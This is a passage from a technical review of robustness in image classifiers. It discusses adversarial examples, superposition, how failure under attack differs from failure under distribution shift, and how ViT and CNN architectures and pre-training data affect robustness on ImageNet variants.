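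Li and colleagues trained networks with each of four methods on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, then trained a linear classifier on the learned features. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with the original images. The lowest ratio among the four methods was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. Ilyas and colleagues' figures for the two datasets, from supervised training alone, were almost equal. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method. In line with this, adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between networks trained by different methods.

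The low ratio has another possible explanation. A picture in the non-robust dataset looks mostly like its random starting image, and only a faint pattern matches its label. For example, a picture labeled "ship" may look like a frog. If a method never uses labels, nothing in its training favors the faint pattern over the frog, so the linear classifier must predict "ship" from features that mostly describe a frog. The result would then show that these methods do not readily pick up non-robust features, which could still contain information about the class.

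On either reading, the training method affects which features a network uses, as it did with ViTs' use of patch arrangement. The low ratio does not contradict Ilyas and colleagues' definition, which requires only that a useful feature correlate with the label.

Li and colleagues also question the robust dataset. They attacked networks trained on it with AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD. Networks trained with supervised learning were 18.9% accurate against attacks of Euclidean size 0.5, slightly below the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. Networks trained with contrastive learning were 0.2% accurate against attacks that could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. Li and colleagues conclude that robust features in the data are not enough, and that training must also deal with attacks.

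### Separating features from bugs

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, turned Nakkiran's distinction into a measurement. They trained four extra copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and averaged their outputs, written $\tilde f$ below. A perturbation that changes features of the data should also affect these copies, while one that exploits a bug should leave their predictions alone. The score is

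$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{\text{src}}) \,\Vert\, \tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{r}$$

The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the copies' class probabilities for the source image and the attacked image, which measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The denominator $r$ is the average distance between the copies' outputs for ordinary images of the same two classes. A score near 1 means that the copies' outputs differ as much as they would for ordinary images of, say, a dog and a ship. A score near 0 indicates a bug.

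For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the mix of bugs and features depended on the size of the attack. With changes of 1 step out of 255 per colour value, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1. The share fell to 39.6% at 3 steps and 0.2% at 8 steps. Bugs thus seem to need smaller perturbations, but standard attacks mostly change features when larger perturbations are allowed.

Crawford and colleagues found a second difference when they applied random crops, rotations and colour changes to attacked images. Ordinary PGD examples kept the target label in 95.1% of cases. Examples built like Nakkiran's kept it in only 3.9% and usually went back to the correct label.

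They then used the score to examine the weakness of the robust dataset. They built their own version of the dataset and compared a network trained on it with an adversarially trained network.

| Training | No attack | 3 steps out of 255 | 8 steps out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Original images, adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Robust dataset, ordinary | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |

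Training on the robust dataset gives fair protection against small attacks but almost none at 8 steps, where accuracy is 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Most of the successful attacks on the robust-dataset network at 8 steps appeared to change features rather than exploit bugs, since only 9.6% of them scored below 0.1.

Crawford and colleagues conclude that the robust dataset still contains non-robust features. If robust features are partly made of non-robust ones, as the entanglement results suggest, a network trained normally on that dataset can still learn the non-robust parts. They therefore reject Li and colleagues' inference that robust features are not enough, and instead blame the attempt to put those features into a dataset. Their conclusion weakens Ilyas and colleagues' claim to have separated the two kinds of feature, but it does not affect the deterministic-target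 result. Crawford and colleagues repeated that experiment and got 33.4%. Other groups' results with ordinary PGD range from 21.9% to 43.7%, so the effect replicates, though its size varies.

The score depends on the assumption that whatever transfers between copies is a feature of the data, but networks with the same architecture and training procedure might also share flaws.

### Superposition

A shared flaw of this kind could come from the way networks store information. Interpretability researchers often describe a network's internal features as directions in the space of its activations. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and direction $v_i$ of length 1, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

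$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

where $h$ is the layer's activation vector. The sum on the right is interference from other features. It stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once. An attacker can slightly activate many features whose interference adds up in the same direction, and so produce a strong reading for "ship" from features that have little to do with ships.

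In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained toy networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and varied the amount of superposition by changing how sparse the features were. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They also found that adversarially trained ResNet18s on ImageNet had activations that were easier to reconstruct with sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations into separate features, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They could not test whether reducing superposition makes a ResNet18 more robust, because no method existed for reducing it directly in such a network.

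They also suggest why a new network can learn from the wrongly labelled images. A perturbation towards "ship" activates a mixture of features that are useful for other purposes, and the new network can learn from this mixture. They only sketch this explanation and did not test it on Ilyas and colleagues' datasets. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that vulnerability in a toy model more than triples as superposition forms, but cautions that a formula for the attack does not show that superposition is the source of the vulnerability.

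Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) make the more limited claim, in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. In small linear networks, they calculated the best attack from the directions of the class features. The attacks that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated attack, where 1 is a perfect match and random perturbations scored about 0. As the networks' internal geometry became more similar, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%.

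An attack can thus transfer because two networks have the same pattern of interference, even if the perturbation resembles nothing in the target class. Such an attack would count as feature-based under Crawford and colleagues' score. But Stevinson and colleagues also found that correlations in the data shape the interference, so properties of the data and flaws in the network are less distinct than participants in the original dispute assumed.

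They extended the work to small ViTs trained on CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets. A narrow layer before the classifier forced the class directions to overlap, and successful attacks again had the predicted structure. They report that in ViTs without the narrow layer, weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, can compress the representation enough to create similar overlap.

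## How failure under attack differs from failure under distribution shift

The dispute over Ilyas and colleagues' experiments was about attacks, while Qin and colleagues' evidence comes from distribution shift. These two kinds of non-robustness differ in almost every practical way.

| | Non-robust under perturbation | Non-robust under shift |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The colour values of an image, while the object stays the same | The source or style of the images, such as the setting, the weather or the medium |
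| Who or what changes it | An attacker, who computes the change for a particular image and model | Cameras, artists, or a new place of use, none of which respond to the model |
| Size of the change | Usually a few steps out of 255 per colour value | No limit, and every pixel may differ |
| Whether people notice | Rarely | Usually, though they still recognise the object |
| How researchers test it | With an attack algorithm such as PGD | With a fixed test set such as ImageNet-R |
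| What reduces the weakness | Adversarial training | No general remedy, though more varied training images help with some shifts |

### The two definitions as formulas

For a feature $f$ that is useful on the training distribution $D$, robustness under perturbation depends on Ilyas and colleagues' average under attack:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

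For robustness under shift, one keeps the same function $f$ and takes the ordinary average over a new distribution $D'$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D'}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big]$$

The feature is non-robust under shift if this average is much lower than on $D$, or even zero or negative. A feature can be robust for one $D'$ and non-robust for another. For example, feather texture may predict the label well on new photographs of magpies but badly on drawings of them.

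Although the shift formula has no worst case, robustness under attack guarantees robustness under shift in one situation, when the shift moves every image by no more than the attacker could and leaves the labels unchanged. Average accuracy under the shift then cannot be lower than average accuracy under attack. Few real shifts are that small. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) calculate that Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a colour scale from 0 to 1, typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by a Euclidean distance of about 5.5. The largest attack in Ilyas and colleagues' main comparison could move an image by at most 0.5.

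### A background cue and a faint pattern

Outside that situation, a feature can be robust in either sense without being robust in the other. Suppose a classifier must distinguish cows ($y = 1$) from ducks ($y = -1$). One feature measures how much the background looks like pasture rather than water, and has mean $y$ and standard deviation 0.5. Another measures a faint pixel pattern in the animal's coat or plumage, and has mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation 0.05. Both means are two standard deviations from zero, so a classifier that uses only the sign of either feature is right 97.7% of the time.

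| Classifier uses | Training distribution | Attack that moves each number by 0.2 | Backgrounds no longer match the animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 97.7% | 94.5% | 50.0% |
| Faint pattern only | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% |

The attack lowers the background's mean from 1 to 0.8, which is still 1.6 standard deviations on the correct side of zero, but it moves the pattern's mean from 0.1 to −0.1, two standard deviations on the wrong side. Under a distribution shift in which cows and ducks each appear equally often on pasture and water, the background carries no information about the animal, while the pattern predicts the animal as well as it did before the shift.

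The example assumes that the shift leaves the pattern intact. A coat pattern might survive a change of scenery but disappear in a blurred photograph. In-distribution accuracy is 97.7% for both classifiers, so it can't be used to predict either failure.

### Excessive invariance

Both formulas measure whether a feature still indicates the right class after a change, but it is less clear that a scrambled image has a right class. Scrambling removes some or all of the image's meaning, often without changing the model's answer, whereas an adversarial example changes the answer while keeping the meaning.

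Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied this second kind of error, in which a model ignores changes that matter for the task. They compare a classifier $D$ with an oracle $o$, such as a person, who gives the true class. In simplified form, a changed image $x^*$ reveals excessive sensitivity or excessive invariance as follows:

$$\text{sensitivity:}\quad D(x^*) \neq D(x), \quad o(x^*) = o(x)$$
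$$\text{invariance:}\quad D(x^*) = D(x), \quad o(x^*) \neq o(x)$$

To find examples of excessive invariance, researchers built a network that loses no information, so they could run it backwards from its output to the original image. For an ImageNet picture, 1,000 of the output numbers are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. The researchers combined the class scores of one picture with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second picture, yet the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first.

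The network's ImageNet error rate was 29.5%, close to a ResNet18's 30.4%, so it was a reasonably normal classifier. A ResNet-152 cannot be run backwards, but gradient descent found similar images for it too, with nearly matching scores.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to cross-entropy, the standard training loss. It falls when the network becomes more confident in the correct label, whatever evidence the network uses. If feathers alone identify a magpie with near certainty, learning the bird's outline hardly lowers the loss. As a remedy, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and they train the network to make that classifier fail. This moves the information about the class into the scores. They prove that the method works against certain shifts, provided the training fully succeeds.

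### When robustness to attack causes invariance

Training a model to resist attacks can worsen excessive invariance, in which the model's prediction stays the same even though the correct label has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They could turn a 3 into a 5, for instance, by changing only 20 pixels.

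In one test, a researcher edited 50 images of digits by hand, changing each pixel by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 88% of these images, at least 70% of the human evaluators agreed on a new label. A model mathematically proven to be at least 87% accurate under any change of this size agreed with people on 12% of the edited images. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the model would keep the original label, and most of these images no longer showed the original digit.

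When an automated version of the attack changed the label people gave an image, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for the robust models.

The explanation starts from the smallest change that turns an image $x$ with label $y$ into a different class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\lVert\Delta\rVert : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the human label, and $\bot$ marks images that people cannot label. A model that resists changes larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$ will keep the old answer for some images whose class has changed. If it resists only smaller changes, it may still be sensitive to larger ones that people consider harmless. Tramèr and colleagues give an ImageNet example in which replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the picture by a Euclidean distance of 19, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible.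 A limit on distance alone therefore cannot make a model respond to the pineapple and ignore the noise.

Tramèr and colleagues count an image as an invariance example only if people assign it a different class. When a magpie's patches are scrambled, the model's answer is correct if people can still recognise the bird, and if nobody can tell what the image shows, it belongs to $\bot$ and does not count. Qin and colleagues' finding is therefore a related failure that needs a broader definition, in which the right response to an unrecognisable image is low confidence in every class.

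Tramèr and colleagues also describe overly robust features, which predict the label in a particular dataset and withstand large perturbations but have little to do with what defines the class. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST, even under changes of 0.4 per pixel, but would presumably be a poor guide to handwriting in general. This feature, like a pasture background used to recognize cows, withstands perturbation but probably not distribution shift.

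Adversarial training penalises a model for changing its answer, but not for keeping it after the image has lost its meaning. There is therefore no obvious reason why it should stop a ViT from recognising scrambled images.

### Noise and fog

The two weaknesses might still have a common cause. One comment in the published discussion of Ilyas and colleagues' paper argued that models rely on superficial statistics of the training data, and that attacks are the worst case of distribution shift. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues make a similar argument in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), citing a version of MNIST in which the location of a single pixel reveals the label. A network can do very well on the training data by reading that pixel, so it need not learn anything else, and it fails when the pixel is removed.

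Engstrom and colleagues agreed in their reply that small perturbations are only a small part of what models should withstand. They added that their own work was about whether models use patterns that people cannot perceive.

If the cause is the same, making a model robust to attacks should also make it robust to shifts. For random noise there is a good theoretical reason to expect this. Ford and colleagues show that when a linear classifier has an error rate $\mu$ on noisy copies of an image, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

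$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

For a linear classifier with an error rate of 1% under noise of $\sigma = 0.1$, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image, while a typical noisy copy is about 5.5 away. The noise spreads over 3,072 colour values, so very little of it points towards the decision boundary, whereas an attacker can move the image straight there. Neural networks are not linear, but the ones that Ford and colleagues tested came close to this relationship. A network's error rate on noisy images therefore roughly predicts how close its adversarial examples are. Consistent with this, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced errors on both adversarial and noisy images.

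It made other shifts worse. On images with the most severe loss of contrast, the ordinary network was 85.7% accurate and the adversarially trained one 55.3%. (The comment on Ilyas and colleagues' paper gives these figures for fog, but Ford and colleagues report them for contrast. Accuracy under severe fog also dropped.)

Yin and colleagues compared another pair of CIFAR-10 networks. The figures for each corruption are averages over five levels of severity.

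| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 68.8% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% |

Whether this counts as an improvement depends on the metric. Average accuracy rises by almost 4 percentage points, but mean corruption error worsens from 100 to 108. Mean corruption error takes the error rate on each corruption as a percentage of the ordinary network's, then averages these percentages. The ordinary network made few mistakes on foggy images, so additional mistakes there raise the score sharply.

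Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by spatial frequency. Noise and blur mostly affect fine detail, while fog and low contrast mostly affect gradual changes in brightness across the image. Adversarial training made the network less sensitive to fine detail and more dependent on the gradual changes. They tested this by adding noise restricted to particular frequencies. The adversarially trained network did far better than the ordinary one on high-frequency noise, but made more than twice as many errors when the noise contained only the lowest frequencies.

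The explanation works less well for fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequencies as fog, which should have prepared it for foggy images. Instead, its accuracy under the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than gradual changes, because most of the content in natural images is at low frequencies.

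### Medical images

Results from medical imaging give more support to the idea that the two kinds of non-robustness go together. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained CNNs on five datasets of small images, including tissue slides (PathMNIST) and retinal scans (OctMNIST). They used a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on ordinary images against stability under attack. They then tested the networks on images with artificial corruptions such as noise, blur, altered contrast and JPEG compression, and measured balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight.

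| Dataset and test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, undamaged | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| PathMNIST, corrupted | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| OctMNIST, undamaged | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| OctMNIST, corrupted | 27.7% | 60.9% |

On corrupted retinal scans, the ordinary network was barely better than guessing among the four classes. Adversarial training more than doubled its accuracy on these scans but lowered its accuracy on undamaged scans by about 10 points. Lower in-distribution accuracy normally predicts lower accuracy under shift, so these gains are clear evidence of higher effective robustness.

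Mouton and colleagues also repeated the experiment with wrongly labelled adversarial images, using random targets. The resulting networks reached 59.2% accuracy on undamaged PathMNIST images, where guessing would give 11%. Most of them fell to just above chance when the images were corrupted. This suggests that the features they learned from the perturbations were non-robust to both attack and distribution shift, although random targets can also leak some robust features.

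PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, was the exception. The network trained on wrongly labelled images scored 81.6% on uncorrupted X-rays and still did well on corrupted ones, where adversarial training gave no advantage. The features in these X-rays seem to be like the faint pattern in the cow and duck example, which an attacker can reverse but the shift does not affect.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested only artificial corruptions and low-resolution images, and that they did not train the ordinary networks on similar corruptions, though doing so might have narrowed the gap.

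### Backgrounds

Corruptions damage the whole image but leave objects on their usual backgrounds, such as a cow on a pasture. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied shifts that separate objects from their usual backgrounds and found that adversarial training can make a network depend more on backgrounds.

Their theory uses a linear model with weights $\theta$ that predicts a number from core features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which only correlate with the core ones. For an attack of size $\varepsilon$, the expected loss is

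$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2$$

where $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the mean squared error without an attack, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The term $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ measures how much damage the attacker can do. If the attack has a limited Euclidean length, it is the Euclidean length of the weights. Putting a weight of 1 on a single core feature gives a length of 1, while splitting it into 0.5 on the core feature and 0.5 on the background gives only 0.71. Using the background forces the attacker to spread a limited budget over more features, so the model gains protection from it even though it adds no new information.

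If the attacker can instead change every value by up to a fixed amount, $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases, so spreading the weight doesn't help. Using the background then helps only if its values vary on a larger scale than those of the core features, because the same attack is smaller relative to that variation.

Moayeri and colleagues tested the theory on 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten trained against Euclidean attacks and ten against attacks that limit the change to each colour value. They replaced the backgrounds of objects in ImageNet-9 pictures with backgrounds from either the same class or a random class. Accuracy was lower with random-class backgrounds, by a relative 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 18.9% for one trained against strong Euclidean attacks. The gap in percentage points was larger than for the ordinary networks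 in nine of the ten networks trained against Euclidean attacks and five of the ten trained against the other type.

The same difference appeared on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water. Breaking the usual match between bird and background hurt all ten Euclidean networks, and six of the other ten, more than their ordinary counterparts.

Another comparison used ObjectNet, a set of photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, angles and viewpoints. The ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was lower for the adversarially trained networks, while the same ratio for ImageNet-C stayed roughly constant. Moayeri and colleagues use the ratio to correct for these networks' lower ImageNet accuracy, but the correction is weak because, on the curves that Taori and colleagues measured, less accurate models can have lower ratios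 whatever features they use. The ImageNet-9 result is more convincing because its two sets of pictures differ only in where the backgrounds came from.

A final experiment gave CIFAR-10 images a slight red or green tint that matched the class in most cases. The more reliable the tint was, the more accurate the network became under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. The tint made the network harder to attack, even though it would fail as a feature as soon as the tints changed.

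### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the kind of shift. The example with cows and ducks can reproduce both outcomes. As in the earlier example with two features, an ordinary classifier would use both the faint pattern and the background, while one adversarially trained against changes of 0.2 would use only the background.

| Test condition | Ordinary training (both numbers) | Adversarial training |
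|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| Attack of 0.2 | 38.9% | 94.5% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.5 | 65.3% | 92.1% |
| Backgrounds no longer match the animals | 74.9% | 50.0% |

Adversarial training stops a classifier from using the faint pattern. This raises accuracy by 27 points under noise, which hides the pattern anyway, but lowers it by 25 points when the backgrounds change, because the pattern is then the only useful evidence left.

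Many of Mouton and colleagues' corruptions resemble the noise in this example, and Moayeri and colleagues' tests resemble the change of background. Fog, a third case, damages the gradual changes in brightness that adversarially trained networks rely on. The type of attack used in training also matters, as the difference between the two groups of ResNets shows.

All the networks in these experiments on photographs and medical images are CNNs. Mouton and colleagues expect similar trends for ViTs but did not test any. If the pattern holds for ViTs, adversarial training should help them most under strong Gaussian noise, where Qin and colleagues' P-Shuffle model lost 22.7 points. It would be less likely to help with an ImageNet-A image of a shovel surrounded by snow, because small perturbations cannot remove the snow.

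## How architecture and training data affect the loss under shift

Nearly all the networks in those experiments were CNNs, so neither kind of non-robustness is specific to transformers. ViTs could still be more or less prone to either kind than CNNs. The first studies to compare them found ViTs more robust under distribution shift, but the models often differed in size and training as well as architecture.

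### ViTs against ResNets

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti et al., 2021) reported that ViTs with enough pre-training data were at least as robust as ResNets to a broad range of perturbations. In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, Paul and Chen (2021) reported that their ViT clearly outperformed BiT, a family of CNNs, across six ImageNet test sets. They suggested several reasons, including attention and large-scale pre-training.

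Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that such studies typically compared a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, with a ViT-B, which has 86 million. The models often also differed in their training images, number of training epochs and data augmentation. Bai and colleagues therefore compared the ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, which has 22 million parameters. They trained both models for 100 epochs on ImageNet-1k alone, and the two reached almost the same accuracy on it.

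| Model | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (error) | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT recipe | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

(Bai and colleagues label the ImageNet-C column as mean corruption error. A ResNet-50 scores 76.7 on that measure in Hendrycks and Dietterich's paper, so these are probably plain error rates.)

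The training recipe explains part of the gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50, but DeiT-S stays ahead on all three shifted test sets. Bai and colleagues tried to transfer its robustness by distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. A ResNet-50 taught by DeiT-S scored only 5.2% on ImageNet-A, while a DeiT-S taught by a ResNet-50 scored 10.9%. The student's architecture mattered more than the teacher's. They concluded that the transformer's "self-attention-like" architecture was the main cause of its robustness.

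The ImageNet-A column exaggerates the difference because Hendrycks and colleagues selected those photographs to fool a ResNet-50. With 300 epochs of training and a larger ResNet-101, which has about the same ImageNet-1k accuracy as DeiT-S, the gap on ImageNet-A shrank to 1.6 percentage points (17.6% for ResNet-101 and 19.2% for DeiT-S). DeiT-S still led by 3 points on both ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet.

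The transformer's advantage under attack disappeared when both models used the same kind of activation function. After adversarial training, DeiT-S was 35.5% accurate against AutoAttack with changes of up to 4 steps out of 255, and the ResNet-50 was 26.4% accurate. When Bai and colleagues replaced the ResNet's ReLU activation function with GELU, the smoother function that transformers use, its accuracy under attack rose to the same 35.5%. No change of training recipe closed the gap under shift, however, and this difference is further evidence that the two kinds of robustness have different causes.

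### Newer CNNs

A ResNet differs from a transformer in much more than self-attention. ConvNeXt, a CNN from 2022, borrows the activation function, normalisation method and much of the training recipe of transformers but has no attention. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) compared it with BiT, ViT and Swin, a transformer whose attention works within small windows of the image. All the models were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. Each kept its own training recipe because the aim was to compare every architecture at its best.

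| Model | Type | Parameters | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R101x3 | CNN | 387 million | 78.2% | 27.1% | 47.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86 million | 78.0% | 24.2% | 43.2% |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 304 million | 84.4% | 47.1% | 61.5% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 87 million | 84.7% | 49.7% | 59.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | CNN | 88 million | 85.5% | 52.6% | 62.5% |

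ConvNeXt-B beats Swin-B, a transformer of the same size, by about 3 points on both shifted sets, though it is also slightly more accurate on ImageNet-1k. Among the largest versions, each architecture is more accurate on some of the tests, so self-attention is not necessary for this level of robustness. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) also reports that CNNs with suitable design changes can outperform transformers under distribution shift.

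Small differences in this table mean little, because the scores depend heavily on image preprocessing. Changing the preprocessing raised the same BiT-R101x3 from 78.2% to 84.2% on ImageNet-1k and from 27.1% to 53.1% on ImageNet-A, a much larger change than any difference between architectures of similar accuracy. For the same reason, this ViT-B/16, at 78.0%, can't serve as the missing control for the P-Shuffle experiment, which would be an ordinary ViT with ImageNet-21k pre-training and lower in-distribution accuracy. Qin and colleagues got 84.4% from the same architecture and pre-training set, so the lower figure may well come from the preprocessing rather than from a weaker model.

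Pinto and colleagues also tested whether transformers avoid misleading cues. For a two-class task, they joined handwritten digits to CIFAR-10 photographs so that both parts of each image indicated the same label, and fine-tuned every model on these images. Accuracy stayed above 95% in all 13 models when they replaced the photographs at random, but fell to about 50%, chance level, when they replaced the digits. Although the transformers could compare every part of the image with every other, they learned the easy digit and ignored the photograph, just as the CNNs did.

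The results for backgrounds and textures were also mixed. On ImageNet-9, random-class backgrounds lowered accuracy relative to same-class ones by 3.5 points for ConvNeXt-B, 4.3 for ViT-B/16 and 4.5 for Swin-B. On images whose texture and shape conflict, ViT-L/16 gave the correct shape most often (47.2%), while ViT-B/16 (30.8%) and ConvNeXt-B (30.6%) were nearly equal and Swin-B was lower (27.0%). ViTs thus share CNNs' weakness of using background and texture as evidence.

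### More pre-training data

Changing the pre-training data can have a far larger effect than changing the architecture. In Qin and colleagues' two ViT-B/16 models with Rand-Augment, ImageNet-21k pre-training also raises accuracy on ImageNet-C, from 55.2% to 67.2%. These gains can be compared with the effects of two other changes in the same paper, both tested on models trained only on ImageNet-1k. One change reduces the patch size from 32 pixels to 16, and the other replaces Rand-Augment with AugMix, an augmentation method designed for robustness.

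| Change | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches of 16 pixels instead of 32 | +5.1 | +3.0 | +4.1 | +0.9 |
| AugMix instead of Rand-Augment | −0.3 | +0.5 | +2.6 | +1.9 |
| ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k | +5.3 | +21.5 | +12.0 | +15.7 |

Smaller patches and more data raise in-distribution accuracy by almost the same amount, but on ImageNet-R the gain is 0.9 points from smaller patches and 15.7 from more data. The model seems to have learned something from the extra data that helps specifically under shift.

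The two models differed in more than their pre-training data. The model with the larger dataset also trained for longer, with about 1.3 billion image presentations over 90 epochs, compared with about 390 million over 300 epochs for the other. The learning rate and weight decay differed too. The gain may therefore come partly from longer training rather than from more varied images.

These figures help estimate how much of the P-Shuffle model's 17-point loss on ImageNet-R comes from its lower in-distribution accuracy. The answer depends on how steeply ImageNet-R accuracy rises with ImageNet-1k accuracy among ordinary ViTs. On the logit scale, the change in patch size gives a slope of only 0.2. Adding Rand-Augment to the plain ViT-B/16, which raises its accuracy from 77.6% to 79.1% on ImageNet-1k and from 20.3% to 23.0% on ImageNet-R, gives a slope of 1.8. With slopes in this range, lower in-distribution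 accuracy would account for 2 to 13 of the 17 points, leaving at least 4 for the scrambled training images. A slope from two models is a poor estimate, and none of these models was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, but the calculation slightly favours Qin and colleagues' reading.

### Images with text

CLIP, trained on images and text from the web, reduced the loss under shift much further. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) compared a large CLIP ViT with a ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.2%. CLIP scored 88.9% on ImageNet-R and 77.1% on ImageNet-A, while the ResNet scored 37.7% and 2.7%. CLIP had no training on ImageNet labels and picked the class whose name best matched the image.

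In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) concluded that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from the greater diversity of its training images. They also tested whether the text contributes, as it might because a caption can call both a photograph and an embroidery "a strawberry". They recovered the original captions of several hundred thousand ImageNet photographs and trained models to match the images with their text. These models were no more robust than their in-distribution accuracy predicted. The study also examined the size of the training set, the loss function and the use of text at test time. Captions still matter indirectly, because they allow training on varied web images that nobody has labelled.

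ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R consist of images from the web, so some of them may be in CLIP's training data. Radford and colleagues searched for such duplicates in 35 test sets and found a median overlap of 2.2%, too little to explain gains of 50 points or more. The many other cartoons, tattoos and embroideries in a web collection matter more than duplicates. ImageNet-R is a change of style for a ViT trained on ImageNet photographs, but CLIP has probably seen most of these styles before. For CLIP and any later encoder trained on web images, an ImageNet-R score measures how well the model classifies renditions, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a style missing from its training data.

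### Attention patterns or features

Pre-training changes which tokens in a ViT exchange information and what information they hold. People often inspect the exchange by mapping the attention weights over the image, but there are reasons to doubt that a map that picks out the object indicates a good model. The ViT that labelled a cartoon axolotl a goldfish was attending to the axolotl. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of transformer failures, describes experiments on language tasks in which researchers substituted very different attention weights and the model's predictions hardly changed.

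Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, separated the two in a ViT. The teacher was a small ViT that had learned to fill in hidden patches of images from ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes. One group of students started with all the teacher's weights and continued with ordinary fine-tuning. A second group started from random weights and copied only the teacher's attention, by minimising

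$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + 36 \cdot \operatorname{mean}_{l,h}\, \text{KL}\big(A^{\text{teacher}}_{l,h} \,\Vert\, A^{\text{student}}_{l,h}\big)$$

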